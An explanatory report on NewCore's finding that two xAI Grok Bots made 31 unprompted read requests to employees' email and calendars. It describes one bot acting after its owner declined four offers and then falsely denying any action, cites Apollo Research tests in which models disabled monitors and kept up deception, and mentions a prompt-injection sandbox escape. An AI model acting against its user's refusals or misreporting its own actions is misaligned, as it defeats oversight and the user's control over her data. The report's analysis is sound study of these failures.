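# NewCore's November 2026 report on unprompted data requests by xAI's Grok Bot

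## What is Grok Bot, and how does it reach a company's accounts?

Grok Bot is an AI agent from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other programs. It can search a mailbox or update a spreadsheet, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only write a reply. xAI, which had adopted the name SpaceXAI in July, launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026. In its announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026), the company promised bots that sign in to the tools a customer already uses and work around the clock. In November, the security firm NewCore reported that two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts had made 31 unprompted requests to work apps. The access behind such requests is an ordinary part of the product, and xAI documents most of it.

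### Who makes it and who can use it

xAI goes by three names. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Musk merges SpaceX xAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026). The merged business announced on 6 July that it was now called SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk would change the name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence". The launch post therefore uses the name SpaceXAI and the current security documentation uses SpaceXSI, but both refer to xAI.

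A fourth name, Cursor, belongs to a separate company that makes an AI coding platform. On 14 August, three days after Grok Bot's launch, Cursor announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company (Cursor, 2026). Cursor and xAI had been partners in training models since April. Both present Grok Bot as their own work. xAI describes an internal prototype that spread through its offices, while Cursor lists "AI teammates", with a link to Grok Bot, among the things it now builds. Their posts don't explain how they divided the engineering.

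Users normally sign in to Grok Bot with a Cursor account. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security*, the app sends each request to Cursor's servers, and Cursor hosts the computers the bots work on, stores the permissions for outside services and chooses the AI model, which may be xAI's or another provider's. A company manages Grok Bot from Cursor's dashboard, and the policies it has already set there apply to Grok Bot too.

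xAI launched Grok Bot on desktop computers and iPhones for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Enterprise customers could only join a waitlist. InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* listed the same plans and noted that people were already discussing permissions and how much control users keep over agents that run continuously.

Access widened quickly. By early September, *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) described five days of use on a Cursor Pro+ account, a plan that was not on the launch list. By 12 November, every paid Cursor plan for individuals included Grok Bot, and Enterprise administrators could switch it on, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*. On the Teams plan, which smaller companies buy without a sales contract, it was on by default for every member, and administrators could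 not turn it off. Teams on certain older privacy or billing settings were the exception. An employee at a company on the Teams plan could start using a bot before anyone in charge of security had considered it. Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot* describes the product as out of beta, though with access rules and prices that still change often.

### A computer that stays on

The program on the employee's laptop or phone is a thin client: it shows the chat, lets the user watch the bot work and collects approvals. The bot does its work in Cursor's cloud, where each user gets a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one) with its own browser, command line and file storage. The virtual machine keeps running when the user closes the laptop. According to SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*, files and website logins persist from one task to the next, so the bot does not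 normally need its user to sign in again.

One user may run several bots, which all share the same cloud computer. If the user signs in to a payroll site for an expenses bot, a recruiting bot can use that session too. xAI separates users' computers from each other at the hardware level, but it warns customers not to treat separate bots within one account as a security boundary.

A bot needs separate permission from the user to run commands on the laptop itself, and by default it asks every time.

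A bot can use the cloud computer to open an outside service's website and click and type as a person would. It can also use a connected app, which is an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack, that the user has authorised it to use through a structured interface. xAI recommends the connected app where one exists because it is more reliable than clicking through pages.

### One task, from sign-in to answer

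To connect Gmail, an employee chooses it from the list of apps in Grok Bot, which opens Google's own login page in her browser. The application requesting access there is named Grok. If the mailbox belongs to a company, Google may block the connection until an administrator marks Grok as trusted, a step that personal Gmail accounts don't require. McAteer connected a work account on Freshdesk, a customer-support system, just by logging in through the browser, and thought the product's novelty was this ease of setup.

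When she agrees, Google issues a token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password under a widely used standard called OAuth. The token is a delegated credential, which means it lets software act in an app as the user. Cursor keeps the token on its own servers, and neither the AI model nor the cloud computer ever receives it, so someone who tricked the bot into revealing all the information it has could not get the token.

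This arrangement does not narrow the permission, however. A bot can use the Gmail connection to search and read mail, draft and send messages, and apply labels. In Slack, it posts as the employee, in any channel where she can post. A bot cannot exceed her own access, but every bot she runs can use every app she has connected. Bots have no identity of their own. SpaceXAI presents that as an advantage because each action can be attributed to a named employee. It also means that Slack will show a bot's message under her name whether or not she asked the bot to send it.

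She now types an instruction, such as a sample prompt from SpaceXAI's *Get started* that asks the bot to sort the unread email by urgency, draft replies to the urgent messages, and send nothing. Her message starts a turn, which is one cycle of the agent reading its context, deciding what to do and possibly calling tools. The context is the text the model is given at that moment, such as her instruction and the earlier conversation. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot*, an early overview, bots also carry memory and preferences from one turn to the next.

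The model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It produces a structured call that amounts to "search this account for unread messages", and the surrounding software passes the call to the connected app. Each such call is a request, whether or not any data comes back.

Requests to connected apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI agents call outside tools and data sources. Replit's *Connectors for organizations* defines MCP in much the same way for a different product. An MCP server lists its operations and the inputs each one needs. The agent chooses an operation and fills in the inputs, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Because all MCP servers use the same format, an agent's developer does not have to create a new method for each service. Users can also add a server that is missing from xAI's catalogue by entering its address, which gives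 a company one way to put its own server between the bots and its apps.

For a service like Gmail, Cursor's servers send the request. It does not pass through the employee's laptop, so monitoring on the office network would probably miss it.

Gmail then returns the matching messages, and their text enters the model's context. The bot has none of her data until this point, so if something blocks the request on the way, the bot gets nothing. The model reads the results and may make further requests, for example to open a long thread or save a draft reply. It then writes its answer in the chat, and the turn ends.

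### Work that starts without a message

Some turns start without anyone typing, because the user has asked the bot to run a recurring task, called a routine. SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines* describes two ways to trigger one. The user can set a schedule in plain words, such as every weekday at eight, or name an event, such as a new email to the bot's own address or a Slack message that contains a certain phrase. McAteer had a support bot check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. xAI allows routines to run as often as every five minutes, and one bot can have up to 50 of them.

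Routines run in the cloud even when the laptop is closed, so nobody may be watching, but somebody did ask for each one. The app lists every routine with its instruction and its schedule or trigger, and the user can pause or delete it there. The app also keeps records of the 20 most recent runs. If the employee's mail assistant searches Gmail at eight every morning, she can find the instruction behind those searches in the list.

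A bot can also start work when another bot messages it. If the user messages a bot while it is working in the background, the user's message takes priority and can redirect the turn in progress, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*.

### Which actions need approval

An approval is a person's explicit consent to a single request or action before it goes ahead. Grok Bot does not ask for one at every step. By default, a second AI model, which xAI calls Auto Review, checks what the bot is about to do and either allows it or stops the bot and asks the user. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on 23 November, says that Auto Review checks each action and that "most actions run on their own". The security documentation says more narrowly that the model evaluates "risky" actions, but under either description the bot usually proceeds without asking.

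When Auto Review requires consent, a card in the chat shows the proposed operation and its inputs. The user can allow the action once, allow similar actions from then on, or deny it. After a denial, the bot is not supposed to retry the action or ask about it until the user sends another message.

An action always produces a card if it matches an "Ask first" rule, which users can write in plain language. Claiming an email address for the bot and adding an MCP server on a private network also need approval. If a user asks in chat for an email from the bot's own address, the bot can send it as soon as Auto Review allows it, but an email that a routine writes from that address waits as a draft until the user presses Send.

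The approval rules do not require consent just for searching a mailbox or opening a file. xAI recommends that customers set explicit limits on sending, publishing, purchases, deletion, permission changes and a few other actions, all of which alter something or commit the user to something. It suggests read-only tasks as a safe way to begin. Auto Review may still flag a particular search, and a user can write a rule against it, but an employee who has connected Gmail should expect most reading to happen without an approval card. This is convenient when she has asked for an inbox summary, but it gives her much less protection if a bot starts looking through her mail for some other reason.

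xAI acknowledges that Auto Review has limits. Users can turn it off unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan has made it compulsory. It also relies on a model's judgment, so the company advises customers to restrict access as well.

When a chat message started the work, an unanswered card stays open until the user sends a new message. If nobody answers a card from background work, such as a routine or a turn triggered by an incoming email, within 30 minutes, the app marks it as expired and reports that the bot did not perform the action.

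### Changes since the launch

xAI has revised these documents repeatedly. On 2 September TechDevNotes (2026), in a log of changes to them, recorded a much longer page for teams and enterprises, with material on architecture, approvals, MCP policy and logging. Companies that had adopted the product in August had less to go on. The launch-day copy of SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines* already covered schedules and event triggers, but without the five-minute minimum or the hourly limits on runs that xAI lists now.

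The approval rules changed later, and in more important ways. In a copy from 23 October, SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* stated that a card from work that started without the user expired after about 10 minutes. On denials, it stated only that "Deny" blocks the action. Within the following month, xAI raised the time limit to 30 minutes and added an instruction that a bot should drop a denied action until the next message. It is therefore uncertain which time limit applied on a given day in early November.

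Over the same weeks, the bots came to need less help from users to sign in and pay. An October copy of SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* told users that a bot might hand over the computer for passwords, two-factor codes and payments. By 12 November, a bot could fill in a saved password without seeing it, pay with a saved card, and read a one-time login code from a connected Gmail account. A company's connected mailbox could therefore also help a bot sign in elsewhere.

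## What did NewCore record over the five days?

Over five days, NewCore's gateway logged 31 requests from two Grok Bots to read data in work apps belonging to the company's employees. Nobody had asked the bots for the information. The gateway held every request, and all 31 expired without approval.

Ido Hoorvitch, a security researcher at NewCore, published the findings on the company's website. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that he attributes the behaviour to the product's design, not to a software vulnerability, so there is no conventional bug to patch.

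NewCore is an Israeli startup that launched publicly in June 2026 with $66 million in funding. It sells identity and gateway products for AI agents, so it already had the tools to catch such requests, and it stands to gain if other companies decide they need the same tools.

### What happened to each request

NewCore's gateway is a server that sits between agents and apps, logs each request and can hold or refuse it. When one of the bots tried to read something in a connected app, the gateway logged the request, held it and alerted the account's owner, who had three minutes to approve it. When no approval came, the request expired.

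The bots therefore got no data from any of the 31 requests. Some of the press coverage suggests otherwise. Ubergizmo describes an agent that "executes unapproved actions" and turns in which it accesses connected tools, but does not mention that the gateway held the requests. Kahan (2026), in *Three Israeli studies, a string of failures*, a Hebrew-language article for the news site ynet, more accurately says that the agents "tried" to reach email and calendars. Either bot may have read company data earlier, during a task its owner requested, but the log covers only what the bots attempted unprompted.

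A request may have expired only because the owner was asleep or in a meeting and missed the three-minute window, which would have had the same result as a deliberate refusal. The owners did refuse four times in the chat, but the requests continued.

Grok Bot's own approval cards are a separate system with a longer timer. According to SpaceXAI's *Use Grok Bot*, if an expired card offered a rule, the user can still press "Always allow next time", and the bot can then go ahead next time. Changing the Auto Review settings closes any open cards.

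Grok Bot usually shows no card for reading, but NewCore's gateway held reads as well. At a company with the same connections and no gateway, the 31 requests would probably have gone straight to the apps without anyone having to approve them.

### What is known about the 31 requests

Thirty-one requests in five days averages about six a day, or three per bot if the two were equally active. That is a low volume for this kind of software. A bot that checks for support tickets every fifteen minutes, like the one McAteer set up, runs 480 times in five days. A few extra searches a day would be easy to miss in the records of a busy mailbox, particularly since they would appear under the employee's name.

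The requests may have been very unevenly distributed around the average. Ubergizmo does not break them down by bot, app or hour, or describe what the employees had previously asked the bots to do. These details would help explain the requests. If a bot had spent the previous week preparing its owner for meetings, a later search of her calendar might be an attempt to continue that work. The same search would be harder to explain if she had only ever asked it to edit a document. The time of day matters less than it may seem to, because the bots work in the cloud. The owner is unlikely to be at the keyboard at three in the morning, but a request made then could still come from a routine.

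NewCore reported the behaviour to Grok Bot support on 4 November, so it had observed at least some of it by then.

Which apps the bots tried to read is also not fully settled. Kahan names email and calendars, but published lists differ on whether Google Drive and Notion, a service for shared notes and documents, were included. This leaves unclear how much of the company's information the bots tried to reach, though it doesn't affect the total or the finding that every request was a read. Until the lists are reconciled, it is safer to name only email and calendars.

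The gateway log can contain only requests that have passed Grok Bot's own checks, so the absence of writes does not show that the bots never try to change anything unprompted. If a bot had tried to send an email during a background turn, Grok Bot's approval system might have shown a card and held the request before it reached the gateway.

The number of requests also doesn't measure how often the bots became active. One turn can include several requests, so the 31 requests could have come from 31 turns or far fewer. A bot that woke up, read its context and decided there was nothing to do would have made no request and left no trace at the gateway.

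Holding the requests may also have changed how many the bots made. A bot that gets no answer from a mailbox may try again later, which would raise the total. But a successful search often leads to further requests, such as opening the messages it found, and the bots never got that far. Two bots without a gateway might therefore have made more or fewer than 31 requests.

Some activity could have bypassed a gateway. For example, a gateway for connected apps does not detect when a bot opens a webmail page in its cloud browser.

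### Tracing the requests to the platform

A Grok Bot uses the employee's delegated credentials whether a person, a routine or the platform triggers a request, so the requests an app receives look much the same. To show that the requests were unprompted, NewCore had to rule out the usual ways the bot starts work.

A message from the employee would appear in the chat, and a routine would appear in the app's list. If another bot on the same account had sent a message, the search for a cause would move to that bot.

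Hoorvitch says the platform itself started the turns, as background check-ins that no message or routine had triggered. According to Ubergizmo, these check-ins leave no record in the chat or its history. An empty chat at the time of a request therefore fits Hoorvitch's account, but it is weak evidence because it shows only that no message started the turn. Ruling out a scheduled task requires checking the list of routines, and Ubergizmo does not report how NewCore made these checks.

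The platform's own features are better evidence that it starts turns no user has asked for. Grok Bot's documentation and changelog briefly mention automatic check-ins and background wakes, but do not state that these involve connected apps. On 12 November, eight days after NewCore contacted support, an update to Cursor's dashboard added a setting called "proactive messages", which team administrators can switch off to prevent independent check-ins. According to NewCore's log, the bots tried to read from work apps during turns that no user had requested.

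The most direct proof would be a record from Cursor's servers of what started each turn, matched to the times in the gateway's log.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence comes from two bots at one company, over less than a week. It shows that the behaviour can occur, but is too limited to estimate how many Grok Bots do this, how often, or whether certain instructions or connected apps make it more likely. Employees of a security firm may also set up their bots in unusual ways. These bots had at least one unusual component, the gateway, and a bot whose requests kept expiring was not working under normal conditions.

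NewCore's commercial interest is another reason for caution. The company ran the test, kept and interpreted the log, and sells a product that addresses the problem. Security firms often publish this kind of research, and the interest does not make the log false, but it may influence which findings a company publishes and how alarming it makes them sound. An outsider could check the count and times of the requests against the full log. The claim that the behaviour is a design flaw is a judgment, and someone who wants an assistant to anticipate their needs might disagree with it.

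Ubergizmo relays NewCore's findings and reports no test of its own. Kahan places them beside two other Israeli studies of xAI's products from the same month, but neither is a replication:

- Omri Segev Moyal of the security firm Profero found that a single malicious instruction injected into a Grok Bot was enough to break out of its isolated environment and gain administrator rights over the server. An attacker could then take over connected services such as email and calendars. Profero said that it had reported the flaw on 24 August and that it remained open more than 75 days and 240 version updates later.
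- The security firm Claroc examined Grok Build, a tool for making apps from written instructions. It found 37,571 active apps on the tool's public addresses, of which 35,578 were open to anyone without a login.

Profero's work also raises the possibility that unexpected requests come from an intruder who has taken control of the bot. The accounts of NewCore's findings contain no sign of an intruder, and the check-ins are a simpler explanation. An intruder is still worth ruling out for anyone who sees similar requests on their own network.

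Kahan writes that the researchers see a systemic failure caused by a culture of releasing products before their security is ready. The three studies together give that view some support, but a list of 31 requests can't show how xAI makes decisions.

Repeating NewCore's test would not be difficult. A researcher would need a team account, a mailbox and calendar filled with invented data, and a server that logs every request from the bot. The researcher would remove all routines and event triggers, give the bot one ordinary task, and leave it alone for several days, then repeat the test with "proactive messages" switched off. If the requests appeared only in the first run, the case for Hoorvitch's explanation that the check-ins are responsible would be much stronger.

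A further run should let the reads succeed, using invented data to keep the risk low. That would show what a bot does with the information it obtains, which NewCore's test could not.

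## What started the requests, and why did refusals in the chat not stop them?

Hoorvitch infers that background check-ins produced the requests. If so, nothing an owner typed in the chat could have stopped the check-ins from starting. A refusal could still have prevented the requests, because a bot can complete a check-in without opening any app.

### Inside a background check-in

A language model does nothing until a program sends it text. In an ordinary turn, this happens when the user sends a message, but in a check-in the platform has to initiate it.

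The documentation mentions such wake-ups, but it is unknown what triggers them or how often they happen. The trigger could be a timer, an event such as a new email, or a long silence from the user. Some agents can also schedule their own next wake-up. If Grok Bot did that here, it would have scheduled repeated work that nobody wanted, which would be harder to excuse than a timer set by xAI.

In September, SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) listed four things that can start a session: a prompt, a schedule, an event or another bot. The list does not include check-ins that the platform starts itself, unless "schedule" was meant to cover schedules the user did not set. The same passage predicted that more work might begin without the user present.

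Once a turn starts, the platform gives the model its context. Cursor says a bot keeps stable preferences, important facts and summaries of its work so it can stay in a role over time without rereading every old message. It is not public whether a check-in includes all of that memory or any of the recent chat.

Something must also take the place of the user's message, probably a standing instruction, written by xAI or Cursor, to look for anything that needs attention. Its wording would strongly affect whether the model makes requests. An instruction to review unfinished work would direct the model to its notes, where it might find nothing to do, whereas an instruction to check the user's apps would lead to requests almost every time.

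The model then decides whether to act, according to NewCore's description of a turn. The bot may choose to do nothing, but its notes don't show whether a meeting has moved or a client has replied, so it has to read the calendar or the mailbox to find out.

xAI advertises behaviour that depends on this kind of reading. According to SpaceXAI's *Meet Grok Bot*, the product page, bots "notice what needs doing and get started before anyone asks". The example is a sales bot that messages its user at 8:02 in the morning about four accounts due for renewal the next month. In the launch post, SpaceXAI promised that bots would follow up on threads the user had dropped, and would become more proactive over time. Marketing copy is poor evidence of how software works, and a routine set for eight o'clock could produce the same sales message. It does suggest that a bot looking through apps unasked was doing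 roughly what its makers intended.

When the model decides to read data, the request goes out with the user's delegated credentials, whether or not she asked for the task. Reads usually need no approval, so once the model had decided to make one, probably nothing else within Grok Bot could have stopped it.

The platform's code might instead fetch data from the apps before the model runs, to give it something to look at. The model would then have made no decision, and its view of the owner's wishes would be irrelevant. NewCore's description counts against this because it puts the decision before the tool use, but an outsider looking at requests as they arrive could not easily tell whether the model or the code had started them.

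### Routines and OpenClaw's heartbeat

Like a check-in, a routine runs while the user is away and uses the same apps and credentials, but the user defines its work and can see it. The chat shows what ran, and the run history on a phone marks each recent run as running, succeeded or failed, with a reason for each failure, but check-ins leave no such record.

According to SpaceXAI, if a user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may also ask whether to keep routines running, and pause them if nobody answers. The company's guide to routines does not mention check-ins, so it is unclear whether those pause too. If they don't, a bot could continue doing work its owner never requested after pausing the routines she had asked for.

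In the same guide, xAI advises customers to give each routine a narrow trigger. It warns against broad triggers, such as every new message in Slack, partly because they make a bot more likely to act on irrelevant input. A general instruction to check whether anything needs doing would be even broader.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install and run themselves, made periodic wake-ups familiar some months before Grok Bot existed. Its users message it through services such as Telegram and Signal. It was called Moltbot when 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* described it as an agent that, unlike Claude and Copilot, takes the initiative and performs tasks it thinks the user wants done. By then more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

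An unofficial guide, Moltbot Tutorial's *Proactive Messages*, describes two systems behind this behaviour. One is a "heartbeat", a background process that wakes the bot every so many minutes to check on things, which resembles Grok Bot's check-ins. The other is cron jobs, tasks that run at set times, which resemble scheduled routines.

The heartbeat is useful because a user who has to ask every morning what is on her calendar may forget to ask on the day it matters. It is also sensible for the bot to send a message only when it finds something worth reporting, since reporting back every half hour would mean 48 messages a day. So a Grok Bot's silence after a check-in is not in itself a sign of concealment. The missing history is a more serious problem, because the owner cannot find out about the check-in later even if she looks for it.

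Users also have less control over Grok Bot's scheduler than over OpenClaw's. OpenClaw's code is open and runs on a machine the user manages, so she can find out what a heartbeat does. Grok Bot runs in Cursor's cloud, where she can't inspect it. When NewCore contacted support on 4 November, users also had no setting to turn the check-ins off.

### What the owner refused

Accounts of the exchange with the second bot differ. In the more detailed account, the bot offered four times to take on recurring work, and its owner refused each time. The bot then said it would stop offering. About 15 hours later, it tried every app it had ever been connected to.

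Ubergizmo describes the behaviour more broadly, saying that the agent ignores commands to stop and that users cannot halt the check-ins by writing to the bot. The article does not quote any such command.

How the later requests count as a failure depends on what the owner wrote. Suppose the bot had offered to check her calendar every morning and she had replied, "No, thanks." She would have turned down a routine. If the bot then created no routine and made no fifth offer, it literally kept its promise. The later requests would still have gone against what she evidently wanted. A competent human assistant would understand, without being told, that someone who declines a daily calendar check four times probably doesn't want the bot to try one anyway.

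"Don't open my calendar unless I ask" would be a clear prohibition, and the later requests would have broken it.

A plain "stop" is harder to interpret. Cursor tells users to send "Stop now" to end work immediately, and notes that this does not undo what the bot has already done. The command applies to work in progress, and Cursor does not promise that it will affect turns that start later. An owner who typed it in the evening and saw new requests the next morning could reasonably feel that the bot had ignored her, even if the command had worked as designed.

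The more detailed account supports only the conclusion that the bot acted against a preference it had acknowledged, not that it defied an order to stay out of the apps. The reports of ignored commands may be a looser retelling of the same exchange, or they may refer to other messages. The owner's exact words would settle this, and they are more important than the number of refusals.

The offers themselves were probably normal. Cursor's guide notes that bots can suggest creating a specialised bot when a job should have a long-term owner, and offering to take on recurring work is much the same. Making the offer four times is harder to explain. If all four offers concerned the same job, the first three refusals had little effect on the bot even during the conversation. If they concerned four different jobs, the bot may have treated each "no" as applying only to that job.

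The range of apps is also odd. A bot following up on a meeting would probably open the calendar and perhaps the mailbox. Trying every app looks more like a general search for something to do. But the gateway may have contributed by keeping the bot from getting an answer from the first app, where it might otherwise have found what it was looking for and stopped.

### Why the chat does not control the scheduler

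Chat messages go to the model. The scheduler that starts turns is ordinary software and does not read the conversation. A message can change the schedule only if the model uses a tool to alter the scheduler's settings.

Grok Bot has such a tool for routines. A user can create or change a routine by asking the bot, then check in the app that the change took effect.

Check-ins seem to have had no equivalent, which would explain why users could not stop them through the chat. It would also mean that the bot's promises to change its behaviour altered no setting. A promise could affect a later turn only if the platform included it in that turn's context and the model then acted on it.

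A refusal also reaches fewer bots than the access it is meant to limit. SpaceXAI explains that tools belong to the user's account, while memory and routines belong to the individual bot. This is sensible, because many bots may need to send email, but a legal bot and a finance bot need different background. But if an owner tells one bot to leave her mailbox alone, her other bots can still use the same connection and may never learn of her request.

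Copying a bot can also remove a restriction. iPhone users can duplicate a bot to reuse it for another purpose. According to Cursor, the copy keeps the original's routines and skills but not its conversation history or learned memory. The copy would therefore lose any rule stored only in the original's memory, but it could still use the connected apps.

The scheduler doesn't fully explain the requests, only why the bot's turns started. A bot that remembered the refusals and took them into account could have ended each turn without calling an app.

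### A running task that would not stop

An OpenClaw incident in February 2026 shows that telling an agent to stop can fail even without a hidden scheduler. The agent was deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, who worked at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. In its coverage of the incident, Krebs on Security (2026) warned that poorly secured AI assistants pose serious risks to organisations.

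Yue knew her agent was already working on her inbox, and her orders were an attempt to interrupt it. NewCore's employee was answering an offer of future work, and the requests came about 15 hours later, in a new turn the employee did not know about. Yue also lost messages from her inbox, whereas the second Grok Bot received no data.

An agent can fail to follow an instruction during a running task for reasons unrelated to scheduling. It may not read new messages until it finishes a batch of operations. A long task can also produce more text than the model can take in at once. The software then has to shorten the older text, and an instruction from the start of the task may be lost. Or the model may have the instruction in its context and act against it.

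These failures call for different controls. Someone in Yue's position needs a way to end the process without the model's cooperation. That would have been little use to the owner of the second Grok Bot, because there was nothing to interrupt when she refused. She needed a setting that prevented later turns from starting or from using her apps.

### Did the model have the refusals in its context?

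The check-in may have begun without any record of the exchange. Grok Bot relies on summaries, and a summary of a working day could easily omit a few declined offers. Cursor advises users to ask a bot to remember lasting rules, such as never sending external messages without approval, and to use ordinary messages for instructions about a single task. A "no" to an offer isn't phrased as a lasting rule, so the bot may never have saved it.

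Cursor also advises customers to back up safety boundaries with approvals and Auto Review rules rather than rely on memory alone. The company evidently expects that a bot will sometimes break a rule stored in its memory.

The rival explanation is that the model had the refusals in its context and did not follow them. Some evidence supports this. The exchange was only about 15 hours old, and if the owner had written nothing since, it was among the most recent messages in the chat, which context-selection software usually includes first. The bot also made four offers, and the earlier refusals were probably still in its context when it made the later ones. If it could repeat an offer with a refusal in context, its behaviour the next day can be explained without assuming that the refusals were missing.

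The model may have disregarded the refusals without deciding to defy them. It may have interpreted them narrowly, as applying to routines but not to a quick look at the apps. The platform may also have instructed it to check those apps. Developers often train models to follow the platform's instructions over the user's when the two conflict, and a model that read the refusals narrowly would not have treated the two as conflicting.

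The narrow reading fits the reported facts with the fewest assumptions. It explains how the bot could promise to stop offering, apparently keep that promise, and still try the apps, without the platform having lost a recent conversation. It does assume that the check-in's context included the chat, which nobody outside xAI and Cursor has confirmed.

The bots kept making requests after earlier ones had expired, but this is weak evidence of defiance. Nobody had pressed "Deny" on one of Grok Bot's own cards, and the bot may have treated a request that expired at NewCore's gateway as a sign of a slow or broken server. Software normally retries in that situation.

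A researcher could narrow down the explanations by setting up several bots on separate accounts with the same invented data. The researcher would give some bots no instruction about the apps, decline an offer of recurring work from others, and tell the rest to remember never to use a connected app unless asked. The researcher would then leave all the bots alone for a day and compare their requests.

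If the explicit rule stopped the requests and the declined offer did not, the narrow reading would gain support, although a difference in what the bots had saved to memory could produce the same result. If neither had any effect, the researcher could ask the bots afterwards what rule they had been given. A correct answer would show that the bot had stored the rule, but not that the check-in had included it, because the platform might load memory for conversations with the user but not for background turns.

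Cursor could answer the question without an experiment if it kept the text its servers sent to the model at the start of the turn. If that text includes the refusals, the model disregarded them or interpreted them narrowly. Otherwise, the second bot began its turn without any record of what its owner had said.

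## Why did the bot say it had done nothing?

The bot probably had no record of the requests and stated a guess as a fact. When its owner asked, one of the two Grok Bots said it had made no requests, although NewCore's gateway had logged its requests. NewCore does not regard the answer as concealment.

### The question and the answer

Ubergizmo only summarizes the answer, reporting that the bot, when questioned, "states it took no action". The article does not include the owner's question or the period the question covered.

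The bot's statement "I took no action" is false on any ordinary reading, because sending a request to a mailbox is an action even when it fails. The gateway held every request, so the bot received no data and could have correctly answered "no" if the owner had asked, "Did you read my email?" That answer would have been false if she had asked whether it had tried to.

A bot's denial can also be true because a different bot took the action. Each bot has its own memory, so a recruiting bot might have no record of a search by an expenses bot. An owner who runs several bots would need to rule this out before calling a denial false. NewCore counted two bots across its employees' accounts, and the coverage does not suggest that NewCore confused them.

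The gateway's log was the only evidence against the bot that the owner is known to have had. The chat was empty, and the list of routines would not have shown a check-in. Even the access records in Gmail or another app would have seemed to support the bot's denial, because the held requests never reached the app.

### What the bot could see

A language model does not remember its earlier work as a person does, because doing something like searching a mailbox does not change the model. After the turn ends, the only record of the search is what the surrounding software saved. The model can use that record in a later turn only if the software supplies it or the model looks it up.

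The model that answered the owner may not have been the one that made the requests during the check-in. The owner sees one bot with one name, but Cursor chooses which model runs it and can choose from several providers. If a different model answered her, its answer depended on what records of the check-in it was given.

The chat contained no such notes for check-ins, so a bot that reread the whole conversation would have found nothing. The bot's long-term memory is another possible source, but its summaries could easily have left out a few requests that returned nothing. Cursor's servers handle requests to connected apps and may well have kept logs, but it is not known whether a bot can search them.

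If a missing record caused the denial, the bot should have answered accurately about work that did leave a record, such as a document it edited for its owner that morning, and been wrong only about the check-ins. It should also have been equally likely to deny making requests whether a check-in had made ten or none.

The reported facts fit this explanation, since the bot denied the requests and the place it would most naturally look did not contain them. But they don't include a comparison with ordinary tasks. An owner could make that comparison in a few minutes by asking the bot about a job she had given it and then about a check-in that her gateway had logged.

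The missing record results partly from xAI's design of the product. In its September article on persistent agents, SpaceXAI contrasted Grok Bot with interfaces built around a chat session, which "unfolds as the user looks on" and ends when the conversation stops. The company wanted an agent that lasts beyond a single session and can take responsibility for work by itself. In an ordinary chat session, the transcript is also the record of the work, and both the user and the model can read it, but that record is incomplete once work can start outside the chat.

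### From no record to "no"

A missing record explains why the bot could not say "yes", but not why it said "no" instead of saying that it did not know.

Language models often give a definite answer when they lack the information for one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common methods of training and testing encourage this. Most tests give a model a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Over many questions, a model that guesses will therefore outscore one that admits uncertainty, even though guessing may be worse for users.

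Questions about a model's own behaviour are especially prone to this problem, because a plausible answer is easy to produce and the user can seldom check it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a study of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a small example. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

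The bot's statement "I took no action" could have come about in the same way. Its chat was empty, which usually means that nothing happened. That inference would nearly always be right for a chatbot that works only when someone types.

If the bot's answer is a guess, it should depend on how the question is worded. A neutral question would tend to get a "no". If the owner wrote instead, "The log shows that you tried to open my calendar at 3:10. Why?", the bot might well apologise and offer a reason, such as wanting to prepare for a meeting. That reason could be as unfounded as the denial. A later admission is therefore not good evidence that the bot knew about the requests all along, because it may only have taken the information from the question.

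The bot's reported denial is consistent with a confident guess, but no one has yet published the results of asking it repeatedly, which would show how stable the answer was. It could have been guessing and also lacked a record of what it had done. The most plausible account is that the platform left the check-ins out of the chat, and the model answered as if the chat were complete.

### Did the bot know?

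The more worrying possibility is that the model had a record of the requests in its context and denied them anyway. AI models have done this in tests. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. The researchers gave models a goal and placed them in simulated workplaces where they could, for example, find and switch off the software that monitored them. Some models did so. The researchers then questioned the models about what had happened. When OpenAI's o1 had acted deceptively, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

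Those models could read what they had done, because the researchers questioned them in the same conversation in which they had acted. The tests also gave them a reason to mislead, since admitting the action would have put their goal at risk. Neither condition is established for the Grok Bot. The requests came from turns outside the chat, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the bot had a goal that an honest answer would have endangered.

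If the bot knew it had made the requests, several kinds of evidence could show it. The text the model received before it answered might include the requests. Its written reasoning, if Cursor keeps it, might mention them and show the model considering how to reply. The bot might also admit the requests to one person and deny them to another, or try to delete traces of them. None of the available accounts reports any of this, but only Cursor or xAI could see the model's input and reasoning, so the absence of that evidence from the coverage means little.

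The bots also don't appear to have tried to hide the requests. Each one went through the gateway and triggered an alert to the account's owner. This is only weak evidence of innocence, since the bots may not have known that the gateway sent alerts. But a bot that wanted to avoid notice could have tried opening the same services in its cloud browser, which a gateway for connected apps does not monitor.

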